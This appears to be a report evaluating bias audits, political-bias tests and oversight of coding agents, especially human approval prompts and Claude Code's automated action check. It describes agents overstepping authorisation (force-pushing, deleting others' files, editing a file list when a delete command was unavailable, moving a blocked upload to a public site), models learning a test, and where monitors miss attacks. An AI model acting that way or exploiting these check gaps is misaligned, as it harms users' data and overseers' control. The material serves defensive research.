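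The audits have more serious problems with their data. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate is between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. Assuming that all applicants with no recorded group belong to the group being measured, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

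Some audits did not measure the employer's use of the tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may include few or none of a particular company's applicants. It also allows test data when real data are too scarce, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool scores real people. For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Two groups could do equally well on that measure even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates and nearly all of them come from one group.

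An audit requirement also depends on someone checking the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the review's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

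Federal support for this kind of test is weakening. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that federal guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes between groups, whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, dates the opinion to June 2026 and reports a proposal to withdraw the guidelines on employee selection that employers have used for 50 years. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the government projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The experts Maurer interviewed advise employers to keep testing. Employers may have less legal reason to calculate an impact ratio, but the ratio is just as informative about a tool as before.

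### Political even-handedness

Political bias is harder to test because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The issue has become more pressing for developers since the Trump administration began what Fortune (2025) describes as a campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own tests in late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired inputs. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democratic health policy and one for the Republican policy. Another model then judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were:

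| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In this comparison, Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions that included being even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none, so the conditions were not quite equal. Anthropic also found that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

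Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against those of other models. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. This shows that the models applied the criteria consistently, but two models can agree because they share a slant. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

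OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades single answers instead. Its questions cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones. The models were least neutral when answering strongly worded liberal prompts.

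OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

The two companies are measuring different things. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides does well on Anthropic's main measure, even if it favours one party whenever a user makes it choose. Outside tests often look for that kind of lean. The Political Compass, for example, places a model on a political map according to its answers to multiple-choice questions. OpenAI objects that such questions cover only a small part of how people use chatbots. That is a fair objection to using the map to summarise a product, but a consistent lean would still matter to a user who asks the model for its opinion.

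Neither approach can establish where the political centre is. A test that compares a model's answers with the midpoint between two American parties will count a position as slanted even if it is mainstream in another country. A test that requires equal treatment of both sides needs no midpoint, but it becomes doubtful when the evidence favours one side, because equally persuasive essays may then mislead readers about the facts. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Buyers should therefore check which behaviour each test measured before comparing scores.

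### Tracking one system over time

The main reply to these criticisms is that a test can be wrong about the amount of bias and still be right about whether it has changed. If a test always adds 0.05 to the true figure, and a model's score falls from 0.15 to 0.10 after an update, the model has still improved by 0.05. In OpenAI's results, for example, even the sample answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own. But a 30% fall on the same questions with the same grader is some evidence of progress.

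This works only if the test's error stays the same, and a model update can change that error. A new model may respond differently to lettered choices, or learn to recognise questions about bias. Developers can also train a model against the test. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and a model trained that way may improve more on the test than in use.

A company that wants to track one system should therefore run the old and new versions side by side, with the same grader and in several formats, and ignore any change smaller than the spread in scores between formats. It should also keep some questions out of training. If the score improves on the familiar questions but not on these, the model has probably learned the test.

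## People approving an agent's actions

The most direct way to control an agent is to make it ask permission before it acts. An approval prompt usually shows the text of a command or an edit to a file. The person can allow or refuse the action, and can often tell the program to stop asking about actions of that kind. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from programmers, because a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex may ask one user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

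### Why a short command can hide its effects

To judge a proposed action, a person needs to know which files, data and outside services it will use or change, whether the task requires it, and whether anyone can undo it. An approval prompt for a file edit shows much of this because it contains the new text, but a prompt for a command may show none of it, because many commands start other code that the prompt does not display.

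In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove the files left over from an earlier build and compile the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command. A separate file in the project, the Makefile, determines what "clean" deletes. The user sees the same approval prompt whether the command deletes a folder of compiled files, as in one project, or the source code and its entire history, as in another.

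*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in user complaints. The command `python3 setup.py` looks like an ordinary installation, but approving it permits everything in the script. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, Codex requested permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and then searched the file for the old and new words. One option was to allow this and never be asked again about `sed -i`, which changes text inside files. A user who chose that option to get on with the job would also have given up the chance to review later edits of that kind.

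A careful person could read the Makefile or the script before answering, but that might take several minutes, while clicking "allow" takes a second. The script may also call other scripts or a compiled program that nobody can easily read.

### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting.

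Many users also switch prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. (Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those with a rule.) 62% of users had turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

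Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That is plausible, but the rate doesn't prove it, because most proposed actions are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. A user who approved 97% would have refused 30 prompts, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none. The comparison with plans isn't proof either, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one only to add a detail. The approval rate also leaves out the least careful users, who have switched prompts off.

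A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and approving more and commenting less would have been reasonable if the agents had improved.

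### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous actions, Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study and counted how many people refused it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the answers with the verdicts of auto mode, its own check on agents' actions.

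The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 15.8%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
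| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company stopped any command that either safeguard refused, the number of dangerous commands missed would fall only from 116 to 110, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone would still have to answer every prompt.

The person adds little mainly because these testers caught so few commands, and only slightly because they tended to miss the same ones as the check. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, but even if their errors had been independent of the check's, the pair would still have missed about 100 commands. A reviewer who refused 60% of the commands that the check let through would cut the misses from 116 to about 46.

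The testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention, could explain the drop. But the mix of testers may also have changed. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and unless the timing was random, the late group may have contained more testers who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

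### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. It does not say how many different commands it planted. If it planted only a few, the 1,053 trials are closer to a small sample for judging the check.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a prompt than someone whose own database is at risk, and they knew less about what would count as damage. Anthropic has some data from real projects, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. But these users chose how to run the agent, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

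Each tester encountered one obviously dangerous command. This makes the 13.6% more striking, since subtle dangers should be harder to notice. But it also favours the check, which can recognise a destructive command from its text. A person who knows the project has the advantage when the danger depends on something outside the text, such as a folder called "old" holding the only copy of last year's accounts.

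The comparison also leaves out the check's false-alarm rate, and the 89% means little without it. Willison (2026), an independent programmer commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action refused about 60% of these seven and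 allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they refused 68%.

Yan used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Any of these differences could explain why the participants did better than Anthropic's testers. The participants approved about 73% of all prompts, which shows how much an approval rate depends on the mix of actions. The two catch rates also don't measure the same ability, because an action that exceeds a request is usually less harmful than a clearly dangerous command.

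Neither study tested careful experts. A fairer comparison would ask people who know a project well to approve or reject commands that could damage a copy of it. It would include both subtle and obvious dangers, as well as harmless commands that resemble them. The dangerous prompts would appear at random times, and some experts would receive few enough prompts to read each one properly. This would be expensive. If experts missed 5% of dangerous commands and the check missed 11%, researchers would need about 320 dangerous commands to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing only one per session, to avoid making the experts suspicious, would require about 320 sessions.

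Anthropic limits its claim to typical users. When it introduced the check, it wrote that switching would be "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August announcement, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found no clear link between how carefully they reviewed code and how carefully they reviewed the agent's actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 65 of 97 (67%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The type of action mattered more. 21% said they often approved the reading of passwords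 and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and connected tools.

A final code review cannot make up for this, because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent may read a password file, send its contents elsewhere, and still produce a flawless program. A record of the agent's actions could reveal this, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited those actions.

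Among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review the remaining approval prompts less closely.

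The survey recruited people through social media and a paid research platform, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general. Approving an action without close review is also not always a mistake. For example, a developer who approves an agent's request to open a public web page without reading the request probably loses nothing.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default; people could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

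Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt shows which requests are risky, and `make clean && make` shows very little. These figures are also self-reported. Nearly half of respondents say they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. The groups are different, but the contrast is a good reason to measure what reviewers catch instead of asking them.

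### Damage that users have reported

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Most described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The way users approved actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. A few involved both.

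These counts do not provide a miss rate for approval prompts. People post about an agent that wiped their files, but rarely about one they stopped in time, so the collection includes the failures but not the successes. Among these failures, missing prompts were more common than confusing ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people switch prompts off when they get too many uninformative ones.

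In 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the damage, files or secrets were partly or completely unrecoverable. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair.

### Fewer prompts, visible effects and reversible actions

Asking people for approval less often should leave them more attention for each prompt. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* treats human review as a limited resource that wears out with use. Its results come from a simulation, however, and it calls for a study of real reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* suggests moving reviewers between tasks before they tire and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less over time.

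Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They felt about as much in control as everyone else. Rules help when they settle a question in advance. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the seven unrequested actions without stopping any required work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

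Prompts can also show what a command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives a short report of the effects to a model that decides whether to allow the command. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command but harmless hidden code. The model blocked 62% of the safe tasks without the report and 1% with it. With the report, it also stopped the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. The same information should help a person, though this experiment didn't test that. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, but they may have been more careful people in general.

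Making actions reversible lets the user review results instead of predictions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user can make one decision about a list of changed files instead of many decisions about commands. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts state whether an action can be undone, and how, so that a deletion with a backup looks different from one without. Such features are not yet standard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

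Undoing an agent's changes cannot recover a secret that an attacker has already copied. In 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent leaked information such as a password or access key. Their system therefore still asks for approval before an agent reads sensitive files, and names the file in the prompt.

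## Automated checks on an agent's actions

The action check with the most published evidence is Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the planted commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic built it as a middle way between approving every action and turning off approval prompts, and tuned it to catch two kinds of accident. In the first, an overeager agent understands the task but does more than the user would allow, for example by using a password it found. In the second, an agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy.

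### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the checking model. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and other actions that cannot change anything, and anything the user's own rules permit. It sets aside rules that would allow almost any command, such as permission to run any Python program, because the most dangerous commands could then skip the check. It also lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder, since programmers can review the changes with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that auto mode never approves by itself, such as commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

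All other actions go to the check, including shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project and the start of any sub-agent (a second agent that takes over part of the task). In the first stage, a language model answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the model allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, in a second stage, the same model receives the same material and is asked to reason before deciding.

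The model's instructions contain more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling security logs, searching for usable passwords and changing shared systems without review. They also list a few exceptions and explain how to judge consent. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By default, the check counts only the working folder and the online copies linked to the project as trusted, but Anthropic lets users add their company's own storage and web domains.

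The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so the agent cannot argue for a bad decision, and it leaves out the results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. Including both made the check less accurate on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

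This design makes it hard to trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the check cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

When the check refuses an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check refused, and the user decided what to do next. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, or stops if no one is available to ask.

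### Error rates in March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions that agents had taken for its own employees, and misses on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
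| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more leaks. Of the 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850, and the second cleared all but about 40 of them. The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first missed. Of the 1,000 leaks, the first stage missed 18 and the second wrongly cleared another 39.

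That trade-off makes sense when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be real, compared with about 17% for the two stages together. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent, so it matters that the agent can usually just retry after a refusal. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 actions include those that skip the check, such as file reads. If they do, the false-alarm rate among reviewed actions is higher than 0.4%.

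The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, and a system usually does better on cases used to tune it than on new ones. The 5.7% has a narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it comes from leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

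In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites history on the shared copy. The request is related to the force-push but does not authorise it. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

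These errors are hard to remove because the same command can be right or wrong, depending on what the user wanted. The text of a command to delete a branch, for example, doesn't show whether the user wanted that branch deleted.

### AmPermBench

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave unclear what the user has authorized. Their test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover, and whether they concern a low-risk or a high-risk system. In one request, the user gives the exact name of a job to cancel, while in another the user writes only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

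For each request, a fixed list states which items the agent may change. Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code in isolated environments with imitation versions of the usual tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the check | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, never reviewed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
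| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate of 81% is 64 percentage points higher than Anthropic's 17%. Leaving out the file edits lowers it to 70%, so the edits explain about 11 of those points. The other 53 come from actions that the check did review, and the ambiguous requests are the most likely reason. Ji and colleagues do not think the two rates conflict, because Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work, while theirs deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

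The check blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones, so on these tasks its verdicts did not help distinguish the two. On requests involving high-risk systems, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Retries inflate the number of false alarms somewhat, because when the check blocked the agent from restarting several services together, the agent tried again one at a time.

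The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode's check and 38 with no check, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The share of misses due to file edits depends heavily on the test's design. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited a project file that listed them, and the test counted this as deleting them. These tasks produced 49 of the 51 unreviewed unsafe edits. Editing a list on a laptop does not normally delete files from a storage service, but some companies control live systems through project files, and for them the lack of review is a real gap. How often agents make such edits in ordinary work is unknown.

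Another model, Claude Opus, labeled the actions using the fixed lists. A human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. At the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be in question. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. A more serious concern is that the requests may not have given the check enough information to reach the verdicts on the lists.

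### Stating what the agent may change

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code handled the AmPermBench requests in November 2026. The three agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of them, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the rule that the action broke. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying that it should keep colleagues' files.

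Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and reran the checks on the same recorded actions, without running the actions themselves. One such rule permits deleting only files in the development environment that belong to a user named Alex and to the login component.

| | Misses during the tasks | Misses on recheck | Misses with scope stated | False alarms on recheck | False alarms with scope stated |
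|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column is not a ranking, because each check judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's check also varied a lot between runs, missing 13, then 10, then 16 of the same 24 actions with the same requests. So its 54% miss rate is not good evidence that it had improved since Ji and colleagues found 70% on reviewed actions. The drop to 8% is far larger than this variation.

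Using a more capable model from the same company did not help. Codex's check missed 82 of 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Its false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

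Giving the check the results of earlier tools helped only when the scope was stated. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure, based on Qwen Code's check. With the original requests, the miss rate was 58% without the earlier results and 62% with them. When the scope was stated, adding the results lowered the miss rate from 9% to 2%. A result that shows who owns a file doesn't help a check that has no rule about whose files the agent may delete.

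This finding matters for auto mode, which withholds tool results from the check. Anthropic argued in March that the check rarely needs them. Cancelling a job by its number is an exception, because only an earlier tool result shows whose job it is. In the common procedure, the miss rate for these cancellations was 60% with the scope stated but no tool results, and 4% with both the scope and the results. Supplying the results would also expose the check to anything an attacker had planted in them, and Yang and colleagues did not measure that risk.

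Some of Codex's remaining misses came instead from the rule its check uses to combine two ratings, one for how well the user has authorised an action and one for how much harm the action could do. In one run with the scope stated, the check approved 16 of the 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated low on authorisation and medium on risk.

When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. A clear instruction therefore helped more by guiding the agents than by improving the check, which had no out-of-scope actions left to catch.

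The remedy would probably work less well in practice. Yang and colleagues derived their statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. A real user has to think of the rule beforehand, and may not know that a colleague's files are in the same folder. When people in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them and then approved many of the unrequested actions. Nobody has tested how well checks work with partial or mistaken statements of scope. All the misses also come from AmPermBench, whose tasks are deliberately ambiguous.

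### Showing the check what a command does

Even when the scope is clearly stated, the text of a command may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?*, by Wu and colleagues, introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in isolation. Caper saves the state of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records changes to files, attempts to connect to outside addresses, and reads of passwords or keys. It condenses this record, typically about 60 kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte for the model that decides whether to allow the command. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command, and otherwise restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

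In one test task, the user asked for a database update with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode's procedure allowed the command. Given Caper's report, which showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, the model blocked it. The agent then made a backup and completed the update by running only the update script.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same checking model. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm:

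| Check | SABER (682 tasks) | Hidden effects (102 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's procedure | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The second set of tasks favours Caper, because Wu and colleagues built it from commands whose harmful effects are hidden in other files. Other researchers created SABER, which includes planted instructions, mistakes by the agent and requests that are dangerous in their setting. The improvement on SABER is smaller but still larger than chance would explain. Both checks used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of the Claude model that auto mode normally uses, so neither figure for auto mode is the error rate of Anthropic's product.

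Running the command mainly prevents false alarms. Harm occurred in 3.9% of the hidden-effect tasks when the model had to predict the effects by reading the files involved, compared with 7.8% when a version of Caper outside Claude Code observed them. Without a report, the model blocked 62% of the matching safe tasks. Observing the effects lowered that share, but predicting them did not. The checking model also still needs good judgement to use the report. With a weaker model, adding the report cut false alarms from 54% to 5% but raised the share of harmful outcomes from 25.5% to 33.3%.

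Caper adds only about half a second to each allowed command, on top of the roughly three seconds the model takes to decide. A larger drawback is that the trial run has to be isolated. Restoring a saved state cannot recall an email or undo a change to a cloud service, so Caper disconnects the network and may be unable to show what a command would do over it. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it would not close the file-edit gap that AmPermBench exposed. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the check.

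Caper and stated scope address different misses. An effects report can show that a command deletes Sam's files, but not whether the user allows that. By August 2026, Anthropic had added some information about consequences to auto mode. The check's input now includes whether code is going to a public or private destination and which unsaved changes a command might discard. Anthropic also stopped letting user consent justify leaks of code or secrets. The check should never approve them, and a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

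### Anthropic's later evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic published its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a severity score of at least 7. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

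This is the only published comparison of the two modes from real work. Users chose their own mode, which is one problem, and the percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions, so readers cannot rule this out or calculate a confidence interval.

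The second piece of evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

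Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that drop comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the changes Apollo reported would lower that rate to about 8%. So most of the improvement appears to carry over to new attacks.

For the retest, Anthropic reports neither the number of attacks nor the false-alarm rate before and after the change. The result also does not show how the new version would perform against attacks designed for it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

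### From preview to default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check as a research preview on one business plan, describing it as a safer alternative to running the agent without permission prompts. The technical account from the same month advised against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, reporting that it "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure tested. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. As of December, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

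The verdict changed largely because Anthropic changed the comparison. In March it compared the check with someone who approves every action carefully, and in August with an average user who clicks through prompts. A check that misses 10% or 20% of dangerous actions can be worse than the careful person and much better than the average user, so the two verdicts are compatible.

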